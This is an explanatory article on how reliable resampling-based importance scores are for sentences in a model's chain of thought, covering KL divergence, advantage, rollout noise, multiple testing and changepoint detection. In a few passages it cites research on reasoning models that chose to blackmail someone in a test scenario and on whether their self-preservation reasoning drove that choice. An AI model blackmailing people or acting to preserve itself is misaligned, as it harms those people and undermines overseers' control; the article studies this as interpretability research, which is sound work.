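# How reliable are resampling-based importance scores for sentences in a chain of thought?

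## How resampling scores a sentence in a chain of thought

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The chain can run to hundreds of sentences, in which the model restates the question, plans, calculates and rechecks its results. Some of these sentences determine the final answer, and many have no effect on it. Resampling is a method for telling them apart. The analyst cuts the text just before a chosen sentence and has the model write the rest many times, then repeats the process with the cut just after the sentence. If the two sets of endings differ, the sentence mattered.

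Researchers want such a measure because a sentence's wording is a poor guide to its effect. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) describe two steps from one model's attempt at a competition geometry problem, both of which raise the possibility of a mistake. The earlier step, a general doubt about the setup, did not change the chance of reaching the trace's final answer. The later one, a doubt about the coordinates of a single point, raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. Researchers also want to know whether the reasons a model gives for bad behaviour affect what it does. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling to test whether sentences about self-preservation in the chain of thought influenced models' decisions to blackmail someone in a test scenario.

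The method gives every sentence a number. How much weight that number can bear depends on how the analyst got it.

### Prefixes, rollouts and outcomes

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random, so the same prompt gives a different chain of thought on each run. A *trace* is one complete chain of thought for one prompt. The *base trace* is the trace the analyst chooses to study, with sentences $S_1, \dots, S_M$.

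A *prefix* is the prompt plus the trace up to some sentence. A *rollout* is one continuation that the model generates from a prefix to a final answer. The *outcome distribution* at a prefix is the share of rollouts that end in each answer or action, measured over many rollouts from that prefix.

Two settings control the random draws. Temperature, $T$, rescales the model's raw scores $z_k$ for the candidate tokens, so that token $k$ gets a probability proportional to $\exp(z_k/T)$. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely. Top-p restricts the draw to the most likely tokens. For example, a top-p of 0.95 keeps only the smallest set of them whose probabilities add up to at least 95%.

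The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Generate a base trace and split it into sentences.
2. At every boundary between sentences, generate a fixed number of rollouts from the prefix that ends there.
3. Label how each rollout ends. For a mathematics problem a program can extract the final answer; for a decision such as a refusal, a second language model usually reads the response and classifies it.
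4. For each sentence, compare the outcome distribution at the boundary before it with the one at the boundary after it.

The batch of rollouts just after one sentence is also the batch just before the next. This halves the number of rollouts needed, but the errors in neighbouring scores become correlated. If the estimate at one boundary is too high by chance, the estimated effect of the sentence before it will be too high and that of the sentence after it will be too low.

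Suppose a user asks a model how to unlock a phone that belonged to a dead relative, a borderline request that the model sometimes refuses. Partway through the base trace, the model writes, "I have no way to check that the user has a right to this phone." The share of rollouts that end in a refusal is 40% when they start just before that sentence and 60% when they start just after it.

Resampling generates the whole remainder of the text from each sentence, which takes a lot of compute. Earlier work instead interrupted the model at each sentence and made it answer immediately. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025), which most later work in this area builds on, tried both approaches and found that forced answers miss sentences that start a calculation. One of its problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, rather than 20 (four for each digit),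 because the leading zero drops out. When the trace for this problem is resampled, the chance of a correct answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model starts converting the number to decimal. Forced answers show no such jump, as one would expect, because the model has only started the conversion and has no better answer to give yet.

### Three ways to turn two distributions into a number

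Write $p_i^-$ for the outcome distribution before sentence $S_i$ and $p_i^+$ for the one after it. *Resampling importance* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p_i^- \,\|\, p_i^+\right] = \sum_a p_i^-(a)\,\ln\frac{p_i^-(a)}{p_i^+(a)}$$

The sum runs over all outcomes $a$. The score is zero when the two distributions match, and it has no upper limit. For the phone example it comes to $0.4\ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.081$.

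The score doesn't show the direction of a change, so a sentence that lowered refusals from 60% to 40% would also score 0.081. It also isn't proportional to the change in percentage points. A rise from 75% to 95% is also 20 points, but it scores 0.225, nearly three times as much. If an outcome occurs before the sentence but never after it, the formula divides by zero, and the analyst has to add small counts to keep the score finite. Ranking sentences by KL divergence therefore favours changes that end near certainty.

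*Counterfactual importance* deals with a different problem. When the model rewrites the text from just before $S_i$, it may open with the same thought in other words. Such a rollout is a poor test of what happens without the thought. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only those "before" rollouts whose replacement sentence $T_i$ differs in meaning from the original, written $T_i \not\approx S_i$:

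$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p_i^-(\cdot \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p_i^+\right]$$

The *semantic filter* is the rule for deciding whether a replacement sentence counts as different from the original, and the rollouts that pass it are the *effective rollouts*. In *Thought Anchors*, a replacement passes if the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two sentences is below 0.8. Since 0.8 was the median in the data, about half of all replacements pass. Far fewer can pass for a particular sentence, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the score becomes erratic when fewer than about ten effective rollouts are left.

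Suppose half of the replacement sentences in the phone example restate the doubt about ownership, and 60% of their rollouts end in refusal, the same rate as after the original sentence. The overall rate is 40%, so rollouts from the other half must end in refusal 20% of the time. The filtered comparison is then between 20% and 60%. It gives a score of 0.335, about four times the unfiltered score, but uses half as many "before" rollouts.

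The third score, *advantage*, comes from reinforcement learning. The analyst picks one outcome of interest and gives a rollout a reward of 1 if it ends that way and 0 if it does not. The value $V(s_i)$ is the expected reward from the prefix $s_i$ before the sentence, and $Q(s_i, S_i)$ is the expected reward once the sentence is in place. Then

$$A(s_i, S_i) = Q(s_i, S_i) - V(s_i)$$

With refusal as the outcome, the sentence in the phone example has an advantage of $+0.20$. Du and colleagues mostly reward rollouts that reach the same final answer as the base trace, and sometimes rollouts that reach the correct answer. When the base trace's answer is wrong, these two choices can give the same step advantages of opposite sign. Along a trace that ends in refusal, the advantages sum to one minus the refusal rate at the bare prompt, so each sentence's score is a share of a fixed total. KL scores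 don't sum to a fixed total in this way.

Du and colleagues criticize KL-based importance for two reasons besides the noise that a strict filter adds. It does not show whether a step moved the model towards an answer or away from it, and it can grow when probability merely shifts from one irrelevant answer to another. Both criticisms seem right for mathematics, where a model may have a dozen wrong answers to move between. A plain choice between refusing and complying has no irrelevant answers, so only the first criticism applies.

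Advantage can also be zero for a necessary step, which Du and colleagues acknowledge is awkward. Suppose a model evaluates a logical expression and gets it right from any point in its working. A step that computes one part of the expression is necessary in the sense that a different result there could have led to a wrong answer. But its advantage is zero because the model was going to write it anyway. Du and colleagues regard zero as correct, since the step adds nothing to what one could already predict. That is fair as long as zero isn't taken to mean that the model could do without the step.

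The filtered and unfiltered scores are closer relatives than they look. Du and colleagues define a leave-one-out advantage, which compares a step with all the other steps that the model might have written in its place, and prove that

$$A_{\mathrm{LOO}}(s, a) = \frac{A(s, a)}{1 - \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model writes step $a$ at that point. In the phone example, if one treats all restatements of the doubt as the same step, this gives $0.20/(1-0.5) = 0.40$, which is the gap between 20% and 60%.

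The unfiltered advantage is the filtered one multiplied by $1-\pi$, so the more often the model repeats a sentence, the more the unfiltered score understates the difference that the sentence makes. The unfiltered KL scores also understate it, because KL divergence is convex. Bogdan and colleagues suggest the opposite in *Thought Anchors*, where they write that resampling importance may overestimate sentences that the model keeps reproducing in similar words. The algebraic result is exact only if "the same step" means the same string of characters. For paraphrases, it also requires assuming that they lead to the same outcomes as the original. Du and colleagues did not test the leave-one-out version because they saw no easy way to decide when two steps differ.

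Even a perfect filter on the replacement sentence can't stop the model from writing the removed thought later in the rollout. Macar and colleagues therefore add a stricter variant, counterfactual++ importance, which uses only rollouts in which the thought never reappears.

### Published protocols

Bogdan and colleagues worked mainly with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model from DeepSeek. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and chose ten hard ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one trace that ended in the right answer and one that ended in a wrong answer. The 20 traces average 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. They generated 100 rollouts at each sentence, at temperature 0.6, and left out the part of each trace after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.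 They repeated the resampling with a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same ten problems. These settings come from an earlier version of the paper, which has since been revised.

Resampling can detect a sentence's influence only when the model's answer could still change, so a problem that the model always solves would give scores near zero for every sentence. Macar and colleagues picked a model for one of their experiments because its answers varied. Published scores therefore describe models on questions that they could answer either way.

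*Thought Anchors* also checks resampling against a second method. Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time, so that it could not directly influence later text, and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. They compared the results with a version of the resampling score that measures how much one sentence raises or lowers the chance of another appearing later. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. Bogdan and colleagues count this as support, arguing that the methods capture partly different things and that resampling is itself noisy. The support is weak, and it concerns links between sentences rather than effects on the final answer.

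Later studies changed most of the settings, as the table shows.

| Study | Model | Base traces | Rollouts per sentence | Temperature | Top-p | Outcome | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdan and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 20 per model | 100 | 0.6 | 0.95 | Final answer to a MATH problem | Cosine similarity below 0.8 |
| Macar and colleagues, blackmail | Four reasoning models, from 32 billion parameters up | 20 per model | 100 | 0.7 | 0.95 | Type of response, from explicit blackmail to acceptance | Cosine similarity below the median |
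| Macar and colleagues, résumés | Qwen3-8B | 500 per résumé and candidate name | 1 | 0.7 | 0.95 | Interview or no interview | None |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B | 1,800 per model with thinking mode off | 50 | 1.0 | 0.95 | Same final answer as the base trace, or correct answer | None |

The studies also differ in ways the table doesn't show. Du and colleagues split the text at blank lines, so one of their steps can hold several sentences. Most of their data come from models with "thinking mode" switched off, which write dozens of steps instead of the hundreds they write with it on. Every base trace in the blackmail study ends in blackmail, whereas *Thought Anchors* balances traces with right and wrong endings. The two studies that use cosine filters also use different embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors for comparison.

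Much of this variety comes from the amount of compute that resampling takes. At 100 rollouts per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences takes about 14,400 rollouts, and 20 such traces take close to 290,000, though rollouts that start late in a trace are short. *Thought Anchors* and the blackmail study used 100 rollouts per sentence on a few traces, while Du and colleagues used half as many on thousands of traces. At least one informal replication used only 12. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* proposes to avoid most of this computation by predicting a sentence's importance from the model's internal activations. Such a predictor has to be trained on resampling scores, so it inherits their flaws.

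### What can move a score

Suppose a second analyst repeats the phone example and finds an advantage of $+0.05$, where the first found $+0.20$. The difference could come from four sources.

One analyst may have been unlucky with the rollouts. A refusal rate from 50 or 100 random continuations is an estimate, and it would come out a little differently if the same analyst ran the same prefix again with new random draws. More rollouts always help, and the number needed can be calculated. According to Du and colleagues, the smallest change that a single comparison at 50 rollouts reliably detects is about 28 percentage points in the worst case, which is more than the whole effect in the example. Rollout noise also affects every other comparison. Scores from two temperatures or two traces will differ by chance alone, so an analyst needs to know the size of the noise before attributing a difference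 to anything else.

Perhaps the two analysts chose different settings. If one sampled at temperature 0.6 and the other at 1.0, they measured different quantities, and more rollouts would not remove the difference. Scores also depend on the semantic filter, on whether the chain of thought is split into sentences or paragraphs, and on how outcomes are labelled. In the phone example, someone has to decide whether a reply that declines to give instructions but suggests contacting the manufacturer is a refusal. None of these choices has a single right answer, so it matters whether the same sentences rank highest under any sensible choice or the ranking changes with the settings.

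The base trace is itself a random sample. If the model were run again on the same request, it might never write the sentence about the user's right to the phone, or it might write it after refusal was already 95% certain, when there was little left to change. Macar and colleagues therefore argue that a single trace is an inadequate basis for causal claims about a model's reasoning. To test whether a thought matters for a prompt in general or only at one spot in one text, they generated 500 traces for each résumé and candidate name, resampled once from each sentence, grouped sentences of similar content into clusters, and averaged the change in the interview rate over each cluster. The averages describe a kind of sentence across many traces, but no individual sentence gets a usable score, because a single rollout on each side can only register a change of zero or 100 points.

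A sentence's score also depends on the prompt and the model. If the user adds that she is the executor of the estate, the doubt about ownership may no longer matter, and a different model may refuse such requests every time. Some methods assume that a sentence that was pivotal for one prompt and one model tells us something about others. Du and colleagues point to an earlier technique for training reward models that scores each step with 8 rollouts from a different model than the one that wrote the step. This works only if the chances of success carry over from one model to the other. *Thought Anchors* compares two models more carefully, but each model wrote its own traces. Bogdan and colleagues could therefore compare which *types* of sentence scored high in the two models, but could not check whether any particular sentence kept its score.

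## How many rollouts a score needs in theory

An analyst can calculate the effect of chance before running any rollouts. Rollouts from the same prefix are independent random draws, so the number that end in a refusal varies like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. With 50 or 100 rollouts per sentence, this variation makes it hard to rank individual sentences.

### The error in one comparison

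Suppose a rollout from some prefix ends in a refusal with probability $p$. Give each refusal a score of 1 and every other ending a 0. One such score has variance $p(1-p)$, and the average of $n$ independent scores has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of that variance is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimated rate and the true one:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

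The standard error is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.07 with 50 rollouts and 0.05 with 100. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. So if 28 of 50 rollouts end in a refusal, the true refusal rate could easily be below one half. When Du and colleagues need to know whether a prefix makes an answer more likely than not, they require at least 32 of 50 rollouts to give that answer.

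An advantage is a difference between two rates, and the variances of independent estimates add up. With $n$ rollouts before the sentence and $m$ after it,

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat A) = \sqrt{\frac{p^-(1-p^-)}{n} + \frac{p^+(1-p^+)}{m}}$$

When the batches are the same size and the rates are similar, this is roughly $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$, or 1.4 times the error of a single rate. The smaller batch contributes most of the sum, so if a semantic filter leaves only 10 effective rollouts before the sentence, the error is about 0.17 even with 100 rollouts after it.

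The standard test at the 5% level counts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true change of exactly that size would fail the test half the time, because its estimate is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true change has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. Adding the two gives the minimum detectable effect:

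$$\delta_{\min} \approx 2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Rollouts at each boundary | Standard error of one rate, $p = 0.5$ | Minimum detectable effect, $p = 0.5$ | Minimum detectable effect, $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Du and colleagues use the same formula, in which halving the error always takes four times the rollouts, and their figures for 50 rollouts match the table. They also calculate that detecting a change of 0.1 takes about 392 rollouts per prefix. They call a step consequential starting at a change of 0.1, so comparing two neighbouring batches of 50 would be much too weak. They therefore pool the rollouts from runs of neighbouring steps. Without pooling, a trace of 144 sentences would need about 56,000 rollouts, four times as many as Bogdan and colleagues used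 for a trace of that length.

The formula assumes that both rates have about the same variance, which is a poor approximation for two entries in the table. The entry for 10 rollouts at $p = 0.5$ is impossible, because a rate of 50% can't change by 63 points. An exact calculation shows that 10 rollouts on each side detect a jump from 50% to 100% about 83% of the time, and smaller changes less often. The entry of 0.17 for 50 rollouts at $p = 0.1$ is too low for increases, because the variance grows as the rate rises from 10%. Allowing for that raises the minimum detectable increase to about 0.23.

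In the phone example, the sentence about the user's right to the phone raised refusals from 40% to 60%. With 100 rollouts on each side, the standard error of the difference is 0.069, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.34, and the experiment would detect a true effect of 0.20 about 81% of the time. With 50 on each side, the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.39, and the experiment would detect that effect only about half the time. These figures assume that the endings are labeled correctly. If the model that classifies them makes systematic mistakes, more rollouts won't remove them.

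The second analyst's advantage of $+0.05$ may differ from the first's only by chance. Each advantage has its own error, so the gap between them is noisier than either. With 50 rollouts per boundary, the gap has a standard error of about 0.14, so two analysts with identical settings would differ by 0.15 or more in over a quarter of cases. To detect a true gap of that size reliably, they would need about 350 rollouts at each of the four boundaries. The same applies to comparing a sentence's scores between two temperatures, prompts or models. Detecting a difference between two effects takes twice as many rollouts per boundary as detecting a single effect of the same size, but studies that compare settings rarely use more rollouts than studies that don't.

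### Testing every sentence in a trace

A 5% false-alarm rate can be too high when every sentence is tested. In a trace of 144 sentences, about 7 would pass the test even if none had any effect ($144 \times 0.05 = 7.2$).

These false effects can be as large as real ones. Suppose a trace is flat, with a refusal rate of 50% at every boundary, and each boundary gets 100 rollouts. Every apparent change is then pure error, with a standard error of 0.071. The largest of 144 such errors is typically about 2.8 standard errors from zero, or about 0.20, which is as large as the whole effect of the pivotal sentence in the phone example. The largest error tends to be greater in longer traces, and some of the thinking-mode traces of Du and colleagues exceed 1,000 steps. For a flat trace of 1,000 steps with 50 rollouts at each boundary, the same calculation gives about 0.34.

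How much harm the false alarms do depends on how many real effects there are to find. Using their pooled method, Du and colleagues classified about 1.8% of one small model's steps as changing the chance of its final answer by more than 10 points. At that rate, a trace of 144 steps would contain two or three such steps. Even if a sentence-by-sentence test found all of them, it would mix them with about seven false alarms, so roughly three in four of the flagged steps would be noise. (Some of those would have small real effects, but not ones that anybody would call pivotal.)

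The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. The measured change for a sentence then has to be at least about 3.6 standard errors to count as significant. With 144 tests and 100 rollouts per boundary, the minimum detectable effect rises from 0.20 to 0.31. Detecting a change of 0.20 would take about 245 rollouts per boundary instead of 98.

A milder alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged sentences. It uses each sentence's p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the sentence had no effect. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one where the $k$-th p-value is below $0.05k/144$, and flags that sentence and all those before it in the sorted list. The procedure helps a lot when real effects are common, but when only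 one sentence in the trace matters, its p-value must fall below essentially the same limit as under Bonferroni. Du and colleagues also note that controlling false positives this way reduces power, and that the loss grows with the length of the chain.

Random error affects averages over many sentences much less than scores for individual ones. Bogdan and colleagues base their main conclusion, that planning and backtracking sentences matter most, on mean scores for types of sentence. Active computation alone makes up about a third of the sentences in their traces, or several hundred, and random errors mostly cancel in a mean over that many. Their claims about what a particular sentence did in a particular trace rest on individual scores, so they don't benefit from this averaging.

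### Errors in neighbouring scores

The batch of rollouts that two neighbouring sentences share gives the errors in their scores a negative correlation, and its size is easy to calculate. Write $\hat V_i$ for the estimated refusal rate just before sentence $S_i$. The advantages of two neighbouring sentences are then

$$\hat A_i = \hat V_{i+1} - \hat V_i, \qquad \hat A_{i+1} = \hat V_{i+2} - \hat V_{i+1}$$

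The estimated advantages of two adjacent sentences share only $\hat V_{i+1}$. If the estimate at every boundary has error variance $\sigma^2$, the errors in the two advantages have covariance $-\sigma^2$ and each has variance $2\sigma^2$. Their correlation is therefore $-0.5$.

When one sentence appears to raise refusals by 20 points and the next appears to lower them by 20 points, the most likely explanation is a single unlucky batch of rollouts, the one taken between the two sentences, which both scores use. The analyst should rerun that batch. Rerunning the batches before the first sentence and after the second wouldn't help.

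The shared batches also have an advantage. Adding the scores of consecutive sentences cancels the rates at the inner boundaries and leaves only the first and last. The combined effect of ten sentences therefore has the same standard error as the effect of one, whereas the sum of ten independent scores would have a standard error about three times as large. If several sentences each have a small effect in the same direction, their total can be easy to detect even when none of the single effects is. An analyst short of compute can score paragraphs first and split up only those that seem to matter, but this misses large effects that cancel within a paragraph.

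### Why the top sentence looks too important

Researchers usually resample a trace to find its most important sentence, then report that sentence's score. The reported score is too high on average, even though the score of a sentence chosen in advance would be unbiased. Each score is a true effect plus an error, and a sentence is more likely to rank first if its error raises its score.

A test for significance has the same effect. Suppose a sentence truly raises refusals by 10 points from a rate near 50%. With 100 rollouts per boundary, its estimate must exceed 13.9 points to pass at the 5% level, so every passing estimate exaggerates the effect by at least 39%. The sentence passes about 29% of the time, and the average passing estimate is 18 points. With 50 rollouts, it passes only 17% of the time, and the average passing estimate is 25 points, two and a half times the true effect.

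Correcting for multiple tests doesn't fix this. A stricter threshold reduces false positives, but estimates have to be even larger to pass it.

New rollouts remove the bias that comes from picking the top-scoring sentence. After the first pass, the analyst can generate 400 new rollouts at each of that sentence's two boundaries and discard the old ones. Errors in the new batches did not affect which sentence was picked, so the new estimate is unbiased, with a standard error of about 0.035. This takes 800 rollouts, compared with 14,400 for the first pass over an average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' data, so there is little excuse for publishing a top sentence with only its original score.

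### Bias and empty cells in KL scores

KL divergence has all these problems and others. It can't be negative, so its errors can't cancel around zero. Two batches drawn from the same distribution almost always differ a little, and any difference makes the estimated divergence positive.

The size of the resulting bias follows from a short derivation. Let there be $K$ possible outcomes with true probabilities $p_k$, the same before and after the sentence, and let $\hat p_k$ and $\hat q_k$ be the estimates from $n$ and $m$ rollouts. When the two sets of estimates are close, a second-order expansion of the KL formula gives

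$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\hat p \,\|\, \hat q] \approx \frac12 \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{(\hat p_k - \hat q_k)^2}{p_k}$$

The expected value of $(\hat p_k - \hat q_k)^2$ is $p_k(1-p_k)(1/n + 1/m)$. Substituting it cancels the $p_k$ in the denominator, and since the terms $(1-p_k)$ add up to $K-1$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\hat p \,\|\, \hat q] \approx \frac{K-1}{2}\left(\frac1n + \frac1m\right)$$

For a choice between refusing and complying, with 100 rollouts on each side, a sentence with no effect scores 0.01 on average. That is small next to the 0.081 of the sentence in the phone example. But if the model might give any of ten answers to a mathematics problem, that average rises to 0.09 with the same number of rollouts, which is higher than the score for a true shift of 20 points between two outcomes.

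The number of rollouts matters just as much. *Exploration of Counterfactual Importance and Attention Heads*, an informal follow-up to the work of Bogdan and colleagues, calculated the KL divergence between accuracies, which leaves two outcomes, right and wrong. With only 10 rollouts on each side, the formula still gives an average score of 0.10 to sentences that have no effect. The approximation is rough for samples this small, but scores from so few rollouts are very weak evidence about individual sentences.

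Averaging over more sentences doesn't reduce this bias as it does ordinary noise. The mean score of a thousand sentences with no effect will still be about the value the formula gives, such as 0.01 or 0.09. The bias also varies within a trace, because it grows with the number of answers the model might still give, and that number tends to fall as the model settles on one. A type of sentence that usually comes early can therefore score higher on average than a type that comes late, even if neither has any effect. Mean KL scores by sentence type, as in *Thought Anchors*, need to be corrected for this before small differences between types are informative.

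A more visible problem is that the score becomes infinite when an outcome disappears from the rollouts after the sentence. *KL Divergence*, a page of course notes, describes a common remedy, add-one (Laplace) smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation to every outcome. Another option is to add a tiny constant to each probability to avoid dividing by zero.

The choice of smoothing method can determine the ranking. Suppose 3 of 100 rollouts end in a refusal before a sentence and none of 100 after it, a difference that chance often produces. Add-one smoothing gives a score of 0.025. Adding one billionth to each probability gives 0.49, six times the score of the sentence in the phone example. In the opposite case, where refusals go from none to 3 out of 100, the score is only 0.03 without any smoothing. So with a tiny constant, the sentences at the top of a KL ranking may be those after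 which some rare answer happened not to appear. Add-one smoothing avoids this, but when there are many outcomes and few rollouts, the added counts make up much of the data. With ten answers and ten effective rollouts, they would make up half. A KL score is hard to interpret unless the study states its smoothing rule.

Shuffling accounts for both the bias and the smoothing without new rollouts. The analyst pools the rollouts from before and after the sentence, randomly splits them into two batches of the original sizes, and recalculates the score with the same smoothing rule. Repeating this a few hundred times gives the range of scores to expect if the sentence had no effect. The average of the shuffled scores estimates the bias under that assumption, and the original score should exceed at least 95% of them to count as evidence of an effect.

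### Choosing between KL and advantage

Du and colleagues object that KL hides the direction of a change and counts movement between irrelevant answers. Noise is another reason to prefer advantage. For small changes between two outcomes, KL is roughly the square of the advantage divided by $2p(1-p)$, and squaring doubles the relative error. With 100 rollouts per boundary, the advantage in the phone example is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.069, or about 35% of its value. The KL score is 0.081 with a standard error of about 0.057, or 70%. If one sentence has twice the KL score of another, that is usually no evidence that it matters more.

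Irrelevant answers also reduce a test's power. Suppose the chance of the answer of interest rises from 40% to 60%, and nine other answers share the remainder in constant proportions. The true KL divergence is 0.081, the same as with two outcomes, but a test based on KL must allow for random variation in the frequencies of all ten answers. With 100 rollouts on each side, the usual large-sample approximation implies that this test would detect the shift only about 45% of the time, compared with 81% for a test of the answer of interest alone.

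Advantage has this edge only if the analyst keeps the sign. Du and colleagues sometimes rank steps by the size of the advantage, ignoring its sign, which is sensible for finding important steps. But an average of these unsigned scores is biased upward, as KL is. With 100 rollouts per boundary and a rate near 50%, a sentence with no effect has an average unsigned advantage of about 0.056.

KL is convenient because its noise threshold barely depends on the base rate, unlike that of advantage. With two outcomes and 100 rollouts on each side, a sentence with no effect has a KL score above 0.038 about 5% of the time. The corresponding threshold for advantage is 0.14 at a base rate of 50% and 0.06 at a base rate of 5%. KL is thus closer to a measure of how surprising a change is than of how large it is, so it is reasonable for screening a trace but poor for telling a reader how much a sentence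 changed the outcome.

The better argument for KL is that it helps when there are many outcomes and the analyst may not know beforehand which to watch. A sentence might make a model switch from one wrong method to another, moving rollouts from one wrong answer to a different one. The sentence's advantage would then be zero for the correct answer, and also for the base trace's answer if that is neither of the two wrong ones, but KL would be above zero. Whether the change is "irrelevant", as Du and colleagues would have it, depends on the question. It is irrelevant to someone training a model to get more answers right, but it may be the most interesting thing in the trace to someone who wants to know how the model solves the problem. Similarly, in the blackmail scenarios, a sentence could move the model between two intermediate responses without changing how often it makes an explicit threat.

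Even then, KL works best as a first step. An analyst can use it to pick a few sentences, see which outcomes changed in probability, and then measure the advantage for those outcomes on new rollouts. Because the outcome is fixed in advance, the second measurement has a sign, a known standard error and no bias from selecting the sentences and outcomes.

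## Tests on simulated traces and repeated measurements

The formulas for rollout noise assume that repeated measurements of one trace vary like repeated runs of coin tosses. Researchers can check this by measuring the same trace more than once. They can also simulate traces with a known important step and count how often a method finds it. Such tests show that comparing neighbouring batches of 50 rollouts does not reliably find pivotal sentences. Pooling rollouts from many prefixes works much better, as long as the outcome distribution changes abruptly.

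### Measuring the same trace repeatedly

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) took two multiple-choice questions and generated 1,000 continuations for every likely next token at every position in the base trace. They split the continuations into equal, non-overlapping batches, estimated the outcome distribution from each batch, and measured the total variation distance between the estimates. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' outcome probabilities. When there are only two outcomes, it is the absolute difference between the two estimated rates of either outcome.

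If rollouts are independent draws, this distance should shrink with the square root of the batch size, which gives a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope was −0.49, and the distances stayed within about 2% of those from a simulation of pure sampling noise. A larger dataset, with 100 questions, two models and 200 continuations per likely token, gave slopes between −0.46 and −0.48. These results are expected because the software draws each rollout separately. They mean that the standard errors from binomial theory are about the right size in practice, with no sign of extra noise from the rest of the procedure.

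Hundreds of rollouts per position also show that the outcome distribution stays flat or drifts slowly for long stretches and changes sharply at a few positions. Most of the small peaks and dips in a plot made from 20 rollouts are therefore noise. An AI agent did this research and wrote the first draft of the paper under human direction, and both models have only 8 billion parameters, so an independent check on larger models would be useful.

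### From single comparisons to changepoints

If the outcome distribution barely changes over 20 sentences, the batches at those 20 prefixes estimate nearly the same distribution, and an analyst can combine them. It is hard to tell where these flat stretches end, but changepoint analysis, a family of methods from time-series statistics, can estimate those positions from the data.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks, sampling 30 continuations for every likely next token. At each position they calculated the distance between the current outcome distribution and the one at the start of the trace, then fitted a model that divides this series into straight-line segments separated by changepoints. They found at least one changepoint in 63% of traces for a letter puzzle, 27% for school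 mathematics problems, and none for a simple coin-flip puzzle.

These percentages partly reflect choices that the researchers made by eye. The software rescales each series, so in traces where little happened it magnified tiny fluctuations into false changepoints. To counter this, Bigelow and colleagues tuned a noise setting by hand and added random noise to the series. They also picked the distance measure whose changepoints best matched their own reading of the data. The method also tracks only the distance from the start, so if a trace starts with refusals at 50%, it misses a jump from 70% to 30%.

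Bigelow and colleagues ran a second analysis on the same data, estimating how likely each trace was to avoid every alternative token that would have greatly changed the outcome. These estimates did not correlate with the number of changepoints. They conclude that the two analyses find different kinds of fork. That may be right, but it also means neither analysis can confirm the other.

Du and colleagues use a stricter procedure, whose false-alarm rate they set by simulation. It works as follows.

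1. **Divide the trace into segments.** At each prefix, count the rollouts that reach the base trace's final answer. An algorithm called PELT (pruned exact linear time) then cuts the series into segments and fits one constant rate to each. If $K$ of the $N$ rollouts in a segment reach the answer, the fitted rate is $\hat p = K/N$ and the segment's cost is $$-\left[K\ln\hat p + (N-K)\ln(1-\hat p)\right]$$ A better fit costs less. Since extra cuts always improve the fit, each cut adds a penalty $\lambda$, and PELT finds the set of cuts with the lowest total. Every segment must contain at least two prefixes.
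2. **Set the penalty on flat series.** For each combination of model and dataset, simulate 1,000 series in which the rate never changes, with lengths taken from the real traces. Use the smallest penalty on a fixed list for which at most 2% of these series get any cut. In practice, this is mostly 6, which means that a cut must make the data about 400 times as likely. It rises to 8 for competition problems in thinking mode, whose traces run to about 300 steps.
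3. **Test the size of the jump.** Starting from a uniform prior, the rate in a segment has the posterior distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(1+K,\ 1+N-K)$. Draw 100,000 pairs of rates for the segments on either side of the cut, and keep the cut only if the rates differ by more than 0.1 in at least 95% of pairs.
4. **Locate the jump.** Slide the cut across the two segments and list every position whose log-likelihood is within 2 units of the best one. Keep the cut only if the list has a single entry.

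Du and colleagues call a step consequential if its cut passes all these tests.

Suppose that in the phone example the refusal rate is 40% at each of the ten prefixes before the doubt about ownership takes effect and 60% at each of the ten after it, with 50 rollouts per prefix. If the counts match these rates exactly, a cut there improves the log-likelihood by about 20, far more than the penalty of 6. The two batches next to the cut would improve it by only 2 on their own. Pooling the ten batches on each side reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.098 to 0.031, so the jump is almost certainly larger than 0.1.

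Longer segments make even smaller effects detectable. A segment of 25 prefixes with 50 rollouts each has 1,250 rollouts, which reduces the minimum detectable effect from 0.28 to about 0.06. In simulations by Du and colleagues, the segmentation detected a jump of 0.1 in 96% of series with 25 prefixes on each side of the jump, and in 54% of series with ten.

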